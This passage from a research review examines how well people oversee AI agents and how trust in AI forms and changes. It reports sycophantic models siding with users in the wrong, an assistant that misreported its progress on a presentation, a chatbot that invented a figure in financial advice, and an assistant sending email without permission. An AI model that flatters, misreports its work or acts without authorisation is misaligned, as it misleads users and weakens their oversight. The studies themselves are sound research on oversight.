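Judging an agent's finished work takes longer than deciding whether to allow a dangerous command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a visible defect that made an automatic check fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the check did not detect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

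Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects that had usable results. The logs record how far participants got with each defect.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not one that would expose the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
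| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

People did some checking in nearly all the tasks. The problem was more often that they checked the wrong things than that they didn't check. For example, one program kept a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this mistake. Testing a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

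Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they had found the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left it unfixed (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Programming skill mattered more, with beginners fixing 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

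A visible failure seems to have made people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If this result is right, scrutiny can lapse much faster than trust recovers in the worked example of a trust model, where recovery from a single failure took about ten successes.

But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure, so the 50% they fixed immediately afterwards is a modest improvement. The 9% is striking, but it is also the least certain figure. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, although the difference between 50% and 9% remained after adjusting for this.

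Learning about their own mistakes may have helped people more. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done, and their success with silent defects rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice or suspicion could account for some of the improvement. One participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". Participants' confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

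### How the display affects accuracy and confidence

If people check the wrong things, a better display of the agent's work might direct them to the right ones. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web for its user and lists its steps alongside screenshots.

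The first study showed that people can easily miss a small assumption made by an agent. Participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem was that the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed.

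The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. One participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." But an agent can follow a reasonable plan and still misread a price, and a flowchart shows the plan more clearly than the error.

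For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display that linked requirements and assumptions to the agent's detailed steps. Each of the 12 participants judged two correct and two wrong answers with each display. Accuracy was 73% with the original display and 77% with the new one, too small a difference to mean much with so few people. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The difference came from the correct answers, of which participants rejected two with the original display and none with the new one.

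With the new display, participants who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds, compared with 271 seconds before. The display also made people who accepted a wrong answer more confident, raising their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7, though this estimate is imprecise. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest a plausible cause. The display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent classified as met, even when the agent was wrong.

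### Too much trust, fatigue or inability to judge

People may miss an agent's errors because they trust it too much to look closely, because they are too tired to, or because they cannot recognise the errors even when they do look. Evidence of the agent's failures should help people who trust it too much, and fewer prompts or more breaks should help people who are tired, but neither will help people who lack the knowledge to judge the work.

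*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that people miss mistakes because they are unable to recognise them. In the study, 86 Python programmers each judged ten AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. Judging the assertions was their main task, and ten was few enough to hold their attention. They recognised only 49% of the incorrect assertions, compared with 74% of the correct ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Inability also explains some of the misses in *Looks Fine to Me*, where participants produced evidence of a defect and misread it. It less convincingly explains why professional testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

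Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace research on fatigue to experiments from 1948 onwards in which people detected fewer brief signals the longer they watched. Supervising AI can be tiring in itself. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased programmers' workload when they read code, apparently because they had to both understand the code and check the AI's account of it. Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment, but so could trust, because a tester who has approved 50 harmless commands also has more evidence that the agent is safe.

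Signal detection theory can narrow down what changed. It separates sensitivity, the ability to tell errors from sound work, from the threshold, how much evidence a person needs before rejecting something. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to checking AI-assisted work:

Sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Threshold = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

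Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes about −1.64. The table applies the formulas to the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment. The false alarm rates are invented, though 3% is also the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users normally reject.

| Point in the session | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity | Threshold |
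|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| Late, if testers have become worse at telling commands apart | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| Late, if testers have only become more reluctant to refuse | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |

The catch rate is the same in both late cases, which is why Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue in *Beyond detection rate* that it is not enough by itself. They add that a test needs enough false alarms at the start for a drop in them to be visible. The same formula gives a sensitivity of roughly 0.6 for the programmers who judged assertions and 1.8 for Yan's participants who had to approve each action, so the programmers had much more trouble telling good from bad.

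The formulas still can't separate trust from fatigue, because either could make people more reluctant to refuse. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes research that attributes much of the usual decline in vigilance to this kind of shift, driven by motivation and effort. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the causes of trust and fatigue independently.

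One suitable experiment would randomly assign participants to an agent that had made few or many visible mistakes. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of manipulation works. It set an AI system's error rate at 10%, 30% or 50% for 577 participants, who used the system less when they saw more errors. The new experiment would also plant an error, randomly vary how many prompts came before it, and give half of the participants a rest just before it. A rest should reduce fatigue without erasing what participants have learned about the agent. Finally, participants would judge the same kind of item by itself, while rested and aware that it might be wrong.

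| Change to the experiment | If the cause is too much trust | If the cause is fatigue | If the cause is inability to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes more visible mistakes beforehand | Catch rate rises | Little change | Little change |
| The participant rests before the planted error | Little change | Catch rate rises | Little change |
| The participant judges the item by itself, rested and forewarned | Catch rate rises | Catch rate rises | Catch rate stays low |

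Researchers should also measure trust just before the planted error, to confirm that the agent's mistakes lowered it and the break did not. A break might also interrupt habit, so habit needs a separate comparison. Researchers could change the prompt's appearance for some participants, since *The Role of User Behaviour in Improving Cyber Security Management* cites evidence that people keep paying attention to warnings whose appearance varies. Participants also need something to lose, such as a bonus that depends on the finished work, or some will skip the checks because nothing is at stake.

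Planting more errors per person would give a better estimate of each person's catch rate, but it would also change how people search. Becker and colleagues found that students detected more rare targets when extra targets were added to the task, apparently because targets then seemed more common. Detection improved mostly for targets that resembled the extra ones. Planting only one error per person avoids this problem but requires many more participants.

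## Experiments on conversation, human-likeness and flattery

Users who cannot judge an agent's work may judge the agent by how it talks. The manager's assistant replies quickly, writes warmly and usually agrees with her, but none of this shows whether it will ask before sending an email. Several experiments have varied such cues to see which raise trust in a system without making it better at its job.

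### Why conversation might raise trust

People seem to apply some social rules to machines, including similarity-attraction, the tendency to like and trust people who resemble oneself. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) cites early work by Nass and Lee, who found that users preferred a computer personality that matched their own. It also cites Mehrotra and colleagues, who found that people trusted a software agent more when its values were closer to theirs.

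People can also mistake a fluent answer for a reliable one. A colleague who answers a hard question quickly and clearly usually knows the subject, but a language model can write as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right.

Agreement can raise trust even in a user who reasons carefully. In an invented example, a user answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. She thinks her assistant is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or poor, meaning right 60% of the time. She also assumes that its errors are unrelated to hers. A good assistant would then agree with her on 74% of questions (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and a poor one on 56%. After five agreements in a row, she should raise her estimate that the assistant is good from 50% to 80%. This inference is sound if the assistant is one of those two kinds, but five agreements from an assistant that agrees with everything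 would raise her estimate just as much.

### Human-like design in ten countries

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics to nonhuman things. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) studied it in 3,500 people from ten countries in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. Participants chatted in their own languages with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food, and all knew they were talking to a chatbot.

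In the first of two studies, 1,100 people talked to the chatbot for about four minutes and then rated it. Almost 68% found it humanlike and 75% rated it as conscious. But when the researchers asked people to explain in their own words what made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. The more common reasons were the flow of the conversation (32.1%), how well the chatbot understood their point of view (24.4%) and how fast it replied (22.5%). People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil found it more humanlike (3.98 out of 5 on average) than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea (3.29).

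The second study tested whether human-like features cause trust. It had 2,400 participants, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers varied two groups of features independently, which gave four versions of the chatbot with about 600 users each.

| Features | Less human-like version | More human-like version |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Robot emoji; fast, uniform replies in a neutral tone | Human emoji and a name, such as Alex; replies of varying speed and length in an informal tone |
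| Sociability | Factual and focused on the task | Warm and empathetic; asks social questions and adapts to the user's style |

Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the chatbot and played a trust game with it, starting with 100 points that were worth real money.

The version with both kinds of human-like feature scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale than the version with neither. Its users also sent it more messages, but they did not trust it more, either in their ratings or in the game. The number of points users sent to the most and the least human-like versions differed by only 0.002 standard deviations, and the sample was large enough to rule out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations or more. Users also did not find the more human-like chatbot more competent or intelligent, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest may be why their trust did not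 change.

Brazilians who used the more human-like chatbot reported more trust, were keener to use it again and were more likely to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with human-like design but low sociability lowered all three measures. Participants in Brazil, Germany and the United States found the combined version significantly more human-like, but those in Egypt, India and Japan did not.

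Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these country results exploratory. With about 100 people per version in each country, the study could reliably detect only effects of 0.4 standard deviations or more. It also compared three versions with the baseline on six outcomes in six countries, so about five of the 108 comparisons would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The opposite results in Brazil and Japan are a good reason to run larger studies there before deciding whether to design different chatbots for the two countries.

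The result for the whole sample is much firmer, but the game is an unusual test of trust in an assistant. Participants learned beforehand that the chatbot would try to maximise its own points, so a sensible player might ignore its friendliness. The amount they sent is also weak evidence of whether they would believe its answers, although the trust ratings did cover that. The chatbot dates from August 2024, and the conversations were short and had no practical purpose. The researchers meant to preregister the second study, but an upload error prevented it. Three of the four work for Google, which sells conversational AI.

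Speech may affect people differently from text. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026) compared people who observed an AI system's replies with people who took part in the conversation themselves, through software that altered their voices. It reports that those who took part trusted harmless replies more than observers did (3.51 against 3.06), although the content was the same, and trusted potentially concerning replies much less (1.33 against 3.44). Taking part seems to have strengthened people's reactions in both directions. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a longer trial that assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice for 28 days, but it concerned emotional support more than trust in the system's work.

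### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is flattery or excessive agreement with the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) began by measuring how common it is. The researchers gave 11 AI models, all available by 2025, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

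The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either defended or criticised them. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds of live chat. The team instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

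Participants rated the AI on the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, with separate scores for performance trust (e.g. in its capability) and moral trust (e.g. in its integrity). The table gives the estimated effect of agreement in points. Trust is rated from 0 to 7 and the other measures from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Performance trust | Moral trust | Willingness to return | Belief that they were in the right |
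|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict; tone of the reply also varied | 804 | +0.47 | +0.61 | +0.83 | +2.07 |
| Imagined conflict; supposed author also varied | 801 | +0.68 | +0.68 | +0.96 | +1.55 |
| Own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +0.43 | +0.45 | +0.61 | +1.03 |

In the live chat, agreement raised performance trust by 8%, moral trust by 9% and willingness to return by 13%. These effects are modest, but they followed a single conversation. Participants who had received agreement were also less willing to apologise or make amends. In the imagined conflicts, trust therefore rose while the advice got worse, at least by the forum's standards.

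Agreement raised both kinds of trust, although taking someone's side in a quarrel is poor evidence of being capable or meticulous. A user who thinks an assistant is on her side may also come to think it is good at its job. If so, competence trust and alignment trust are harder to separate in users' judgments than in theory.

In the second experiment, participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed an AI had (by 0.56 points for performance trust and 1.09 for moral trust). But agreement made both groups surer that they had been right, so lower trust in AI did not protect people from flattery.

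The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared flattery only with criticism, and in the live chat the critical model condemned the user regardless of what had happened. The gap in trust might come partly from people's dislike of an adviser that kept telling them they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply, but found that people often read neutrality as approval.

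Flattery may also stop working once the user recognises it. Cheng and colleagues' participants often called the agreeing model "objective" or "honest". But people who rated chatbots for sycophancy in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) easily distinguished the highly sycophantic ones from the others (a difference of 2.32 standard deviations). *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a ChatGPT user who had noticed the flattery and wrote, "I can't trust its evaluation." Only about 1.3% of the online discussions in that study mentioned a problem with trust, so such users may be rare or may seldom write about it.

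### Shared opinions, personalities and reasons

An assistant can agree with a user's opinions without praising her conduct. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch measured the opinions and personalities of 1,000 people in the United Kingdom, then had them debate a contested proposal, such as higher taxes for the rich, with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. They randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the proposal and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert.

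Participants trusted the model more when it shared their opinion (standardised coefficient 0.22). They also found it more competent, warmer and more persuasive, but they changed their minds more after talking to a model that disagreed with them.

Sharing a personality with the model did not have the same effect. Introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did, the reverse of what similarity-attraction predicts. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may struggle to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner. On average, participants rated the extroverted model warmer than the introverted one (3.42 against 3.03 out of 5) but trusted the two about equally (3.42 against 3.37).

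Two people can also reach the same decision for different reasons. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested whether users care about this. Their 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a work presentation. For someone who values friends above achievement, the advisers replied as follows:

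- The first recommended the party, because being there shows that you care.
- The second also recommended the party, but because it would strengthen your reputation.
- The third recommended staying at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

Participants chose the adviser that shared their reasons but not their decision 40% of the time, the one that shared both 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people asking for advice may welcome an alternative that appeals to their own values.

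The results also fit a simpler explanation, that participants ignored the advisers' reasons and picked one whose decision they liked. Two of the three advisers always recommended the same option, so anyone who preferred the other option had only one adviser to choose. Under this explanation, the result would mean that 60% favoured the option the questionnaire predicted and 40% did not. Comparing the two advisers that made the same recommendation isolates the effect of reasons, and the difference between them (31% against 29%) was not significant.

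A later part of the study is more informative about delegation. Participants considered six new tasks, such as answering a hostile public comment or screening job applicants. They were clearly more willing to consult an adviser than to let it act for them, even with advisers that claimed to share their values. They refused all three advisers 12% of the time when choosing one to consult, but 38% of the time when choosing one to act. The choices were hypothetical, and Park and colleagues did not measure trust itself.

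### A robot that offers help

A responsive system reacts to signs of how the user is doing, for example by offering help when the user hesitates. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) tested this with a small talking robot that ran without a hidden human operator. Participants had to work out who took a missing robot by asking yes-or-no questions about 24 suspects, then search technical logs for its location. One version of the talking robot answered questions and occasionally checked in. The other also encouraged participants, acknowledged their frustration and offered guidance without being asked.

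In the main analysis of 24 people, trust averaged 67 and 77 on two 0-to-100 scales with the responsive robot, and 39 and 59 with the other robot. Task accuracy was 66% with the responsive robot and 60% with the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few people.

The responsive robot was also more useful. It gave helpful guidance in 84% of its turns, compared with 68% for the other robot, and offered reasoning about the problem three times as often. Participants may have trusted it more because it was a better partner, and not just because it was responsive, even if their scores did not reflect the extra help.

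The estimate also depends on the exclusion of five of the 29 sessions, which Heron and Lau left out because speech recognition had failed too often. In their statistical models, the advantage was roughly 15 points without those sessions and 7 points with them, and the second estimate is compatible with no effect. Assignment was only partly random, because people who replaced no-shows took the next free slot. Heron and Lau present the work as a pilot for a larger study.

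### Whether these results conflict

Human-like design did not change trust in the large international experiment, while agreeing with users raised it in two others. These findings are compatible if a cue raises trust only when it changes what people think of a system's competence or intentions. Eder and colleagues found that people trusted a model more, and thought it more competent, when it agreed with them. Making the model extroverted made it seem warmer but not more competent, and did not increase trust.

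Cheng and colleagues' first experiment offers the best direct comparison because it varied both agreement and friendliness and measured trust on one scale. Agreement raised both kinds of trust. A friendly tone had no significant effect of its own once the researchers corrected for the number of tests, although the 2025 version of the paper had reported a gain of 0.41 points in moral trust. But friendliness weakened the effect of agreement on moral trust by 0.57 points, nearly enough to cancel it. Perhaps flattery seems less sincere when combined with friendly phrases such as "I'm here for you".

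Friendliness may still increase trust up to a point. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 58 people talk to versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 with three levels of warmth and three of competence. Going from the lowest to the highest competence raised trust by 2.31 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.60. Nearly all of warmth's effect on trust came between the lowest and middle levels. Warmth also raised human-likeness by 1.31 points, but competence had no significant effect on it.

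A cold manner may therefore reduce trust in a system somewhat, while warmth beyond ordinary politeness adds little. That would help explain the international result, because GPT-4o is sociable by default and even its plainest version may have been warm enough. The effect sizes in Kadambi and colleagues' study call for some caution, because the least competent chatbot was deliberately bad and each participant, typically a student of about 20, encountered all nine versions, which makes differences easy to notice.

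People may also follow an assistant that doesn't try to charm them. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people whether to approve a budget that experts recommended for a flood barrier in an imaginary city. Participants then talked to an assistant, based on GPT-5.4, that argued against the experts. Its arguments were always the same, but for some people it added praise and emojis, and for some it drew analogies from their jobs or hobbies. In every version, most of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. The plain assistant shifted people's confidence the most. Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably affected their decisions, and neither worked by changing trust. People who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but followed it more.

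Yazan and colleagues gave neither the experts nor the assistant a correct answer, so following the assistant was not a mistake. Opinions about taxes and private quarrels can't be checked against a correct answer either. To find out whether flattery causes overreliance, researchers would need questions with known answers and an assistant that agrees with some users who are right and some who are wrong. They could then count how many of the users who were wrong would have corrected themselves if the assistant had disagreed.

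## Studies that follow the same users over time

To see how trust changes, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly, over minutes, days or months. A single measurement can't show whether a user who enjoys an assistant's flattery on the first day still enjoys it in the fourth week, or whether an email the assistant sent without permission still bothers her a month later.

### Within one session

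Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship Drift*, had 302 people write a short argumentative essay with help from GPT-4.1. Before each request to the model, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it to support them and how confident they were that they could do the task alone. They made between four and five requests on average. The researchers counted a difference of two points or more between the first and last ratings as a real change, since smaller differences could be noise.

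By that standard, trust stayed stable for 76.5% of participants, rose for 15.6% and fell for only 1.0%. Most of the others lost at least two points and then regained them. Participants whose trust rose had started at 4.0 on average, compared with 6.0 for those whose trust stayed stable. Part of that difference arises because someone who starts at 6 or 7 can't gain two points on a scale that ends at 7.

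Participants' confidence in their own ability changed more than their trust did. It fell by two points or more for 27.5% of them, and these participants were more likely to ask the model to edit their text directly. A user may therefore give the AI more of her work because she has lost confidence in her own ability, even if her trust in the AI has not changed.

An essay has no correct answer, so the model had few chances to make visible mistakes. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) used a task with correct answers. In the study, 418 people in the United Kingdom viewed 15 images of skin lesions, each with an AI system's estimate of the risk of melanoma, and rated their trust in each estimate. Trust fell by about 0.002 per image on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.03 over the session.

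The decline was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the introduction to the system that each participant had received. The estimate stayed at 0.002, but it was less certain because the second analysis measured the slope for one of the five introductions at a time. In both analyses, the change is too small to matter in practice.

Ventura and colleagues also expected people to become better calibrated with experience, but found no evidence that they did. The participants were lay people who looked at 15 lesions each, and they had little way to learn which estimates were wrong because the researchers did not reveal the correct diagnoses.

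### After an error

Trust changes much more when people can see the mistakes. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) describes an experiment in which 300 people judged an AI system's identifications of shapes or animals. Some of the shapes and animals were familiar, such as a rectangle or an octopus, while others were obscure animals or shapes that the researchers had invented. The system was accurate in the first phase, inaccurate in the second and accurate again in the third.

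Participants could tell when the system called a rectangle a circle, but could not check its answers about invented shapes. When the system began to make mistakes on familiar items, they also agreed with it less often on unfamiliar ones. They were using its accuracy on familiar items to judge its answers on unfamiliar ones, which is misleading unless the system is about equally good at both. The result also supports the prediction that people trust a system as a whole, though both tasks asked the system to name a picture and were therefore much more alike than sending email and comparing internships.

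Before the third phase, some participants saw a message in which the system apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better or announced that its model had been updated. The others saw no message. Accuracy improved equally for everyone, but trust recovered only partly among those who saw no message. Announcing an update raised trust above its starting level. Trust was next highest after an apology, followed by a promise, no message and a denial.

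The partial recovery fits the time-series models, but the effect of the announcement does not, since those models include only performance and faults. The announcement's effect also shows that repairing trust is different from calibrating it. All five groups saw an equally accurate system in the last phase, so their different levels of trust can't all have been right.

An explanation can also restore trust. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, followed 294 people through three rounds of simulated financial advice. A single wrong recommendation lowered trust sharply and accounted for about 14% of the variation in trust. Trust recovered when an explanation followed the error, and some evidence suggested that it ended higher than it began. People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and regained more after the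 explanation, possibly because they understood both better. However, nobody in the study had money invested.

These effects follow one period of errors and one attempt at repair. A daily user of an agent will see many errors, and research on robots suggests that attempts to repair trust work less well after repeated errors. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment in which apologies, denials, promises and explanations all failed to return trust to its original level while the robot kept making mistakes. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as failures accumulate, and a broken promise reduces trust more than a failure that follows a simpler kind of repair. If the manager's assistant had promised in April never again to send mail without asking, a second unauthorised email would probably reduce trust more than if it had only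 apologised.

An apology might not help her much. *When Robots Say No* cites one study in which apologies helped when people blamed an error on incompetence, and another in which the least effective explanation attributed the failure to a lack of integrity. Sending a well-written email without permission looks more like a failure of integrity. Most repair experiments, including those on shapes and financial advice, tested wrong answers, so they provide little evidence about actions that a user never authorised.

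Researchers also disagree about how best to word an apology. Some robot studies favour accepting the blame, while the study of explanations just mentioned found that blaming outside circumstances worked best. For chatbots, *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that people broadly preferred apologies that explained what had gone wrong, but disagreed about which apology was right when the chatbot had invented a fact. Every participant saw an apology, so the study could not show whether apologising was better than just correcting the mistake.

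Outside experiments, many people report no loss of trust after chatbots make false statements. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey on the subject, 49% of respondents said that such experiences had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a significant one. Respondents may misremember how they felt before. Another plausible reason for the difference is that Pareek and colleagues let participants get used to an accurate system before it began to fail, while someone who already expects a chatbot to invent things from time to time has less trust to lose.

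### Days, weeks and months

Expectations also explain some of what happened when students used GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, for ten days. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71 advanced computer science students at the University of California, San Diego, three times. The first two surveys came at the start and end of an 80-minute lecture, in which the instructor explained how language models work, demonstrated Copilot's features, pointed out some of its mistakes and gave the students a small task to do with Copilot. The third came after each student had used Copilot to add a feature to an existing program of about 23,500 lines.

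| Survey | Trust increased | No change | Trust decreased | Average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lecture | | | | 2.96 |
| After the lecture | 49.3% | 33.8% | 16.9% | 3.08 |
| After the project | 39.4% | 23.9% | 36.6% | 3.15 |

The share of students who reported losing trust in Copilot more than doubled, but average trust still rose slightly. Both can be true because each survey asked about change since the previous one, and after the project gains slightly outweighed losses. The students' opinions diverged. Of the 35 whose trust had risen after the lecture, 17 reported a further rise after the project and 14 reported a fall.

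Among students whose trust in Copilot rose during the project, 57% mentioned correct code. Among those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code, and 54% said that Copilot needed a competent programmer to do what it could not. One student wrote of a file that Copilot had failed to locate, "I had to go and find it myself." Among students whose trust did not change, 29% said that Copilot had performed as they expected.

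Over the three surveys, agreement rose most for a statement about knowing what Copilot would do next, from 2.59 to 3.83. Agreement with a statement about believing its output without being certain that it was correct barely changed (2.42 to 2.55). This looks like Muir's original order, in which predictability grows well before faith, but most of the rise in predictability came during a lecture in which the instructor spent ten minutes explaining how such systems produce their output. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effects of teaching from those of use. About half of the students had used Copilot before, so "first use" isn't accurate for all of them.

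Early experiences can have lasting effects. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from Eindhoven University of Technology, includes an experiment in which people planned deliveries with an AI system in four sessions over two weeks. Across the thesis's studies, some first experiences led people to rely on the system too much or too little for a time after its performance changed. Pochampally and colleagues cite similar research on general-purpose AI, in which people carried expectations from one task to the next and revised them cautiously.

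The thesis also found that trust and reliance were related but developed differently over time. People tolerated a system's errors better as they became more familiar with it. They may have learned which errors were harmless, or they may just have stopped minding them. The thesis warns that such a recovery of trust is not always appropriate.

For *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026) collected written answers from 27 people in a four-week study of My AI, the chatbot built into the messaging app Snapchat. Participants changed what they expected of the chatbot, learned to word their requests better and became more deliberate about when to rely on it. Their trust depended partly on privacy and on what they thought of Snapchat. Fluent conversation kept them engaged, but a chatbot that seemed too human could undermine their trust over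 time. The ten-country study used four-minute chats, so it could not have detected a reaction that takes weeks to develop, but answers from 27 people can't show how common that reaction is.

Different parts of trust in AI may move in opposite directions over six months. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German technical university in three waves. On a scale from 1 to 8, their average rating of AI's reliability went from 4.1 to 5.0 and then 4.9, while their rating of how safely it handled data fell from 5.9 to 5.5 and then 4.9. The share of participants who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. If these changes are real, people used AI more and found it more reliable while trusting it less with their data.

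However, the evidence for them is weak. The three waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants. Some people left and others joined, and the share of students rose from 43% in the first wave to 61% in the last, so the averages may have changed partly because different people answered. Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests and describe the work as a pilot.

### Daily users who carry on after errors

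*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether trust explains long-term use at all. The researchers carried out an ethnography in 2025 of 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore who used a chatbot every day, mostly ChatGPT. Participants recorded short videos about three of their experiences with AI, then gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work. Some brought a friend or relative to a further interview, and 12 spoke to the researchers again later. Google, which sells its own chatbot, funded the study.

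People most often reported a greater ability to shape their own lives, which Beacock and colleagues call agency. For some, this meant doing practical tasks, such as identifying a part of a broken door from a photograph. Others said that AI helped them think clearly, manage their emotions or get on with other people. A parent in Singapore used it to learn enough about autism services to question clinicians. Fewer people felt better able to deal with institutions such as these services. Many also worried that AI would make them dependent or harm society.

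The people who felt these gains rarely changed their habits after an error, even a serious one. Rhonda (a pseudonym) asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it, partly because she believed it had also helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult. Sal, a medical student, discovered only after a long conversation that a chatbot had invented a key figure in its investment advice. He laughed it off, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

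From such cases, Beacock and colleagues reject two common assumptions about trust in machines. The first is that people keep using a system only if it is reliable. The second, which they trace to Muir's stages, is that trust grows gradually with good performance and declines with failures. They saw sharp early surges of enthusiasm, which seemed to make people's opinion of AI resistant to later errors. After that, people weighed what they gained from AI against the harm a mistake might do. Beacock and colleagues conclude that users were mainly judging themselves, by whether AI made them feel more capable, rather than the machine.

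The gains seemed largest for people whose lives were unpredictable and who had little support, such as a woman who had lost a parent, worked several jobs and called her chatbot a "big sister". People who doubted their own judgment were more likely to blame themselves when something went wrong. One participant kept revising work emails with AI, could not stop, and then berated herself for wasting time. More confident users moved on, like Teddy, a salesman who switched to another chatbot when ChatGPT got stuck. An error can therefore lower a user's opinion of herself instead of the system, and a trust questionnaire would not record that change.

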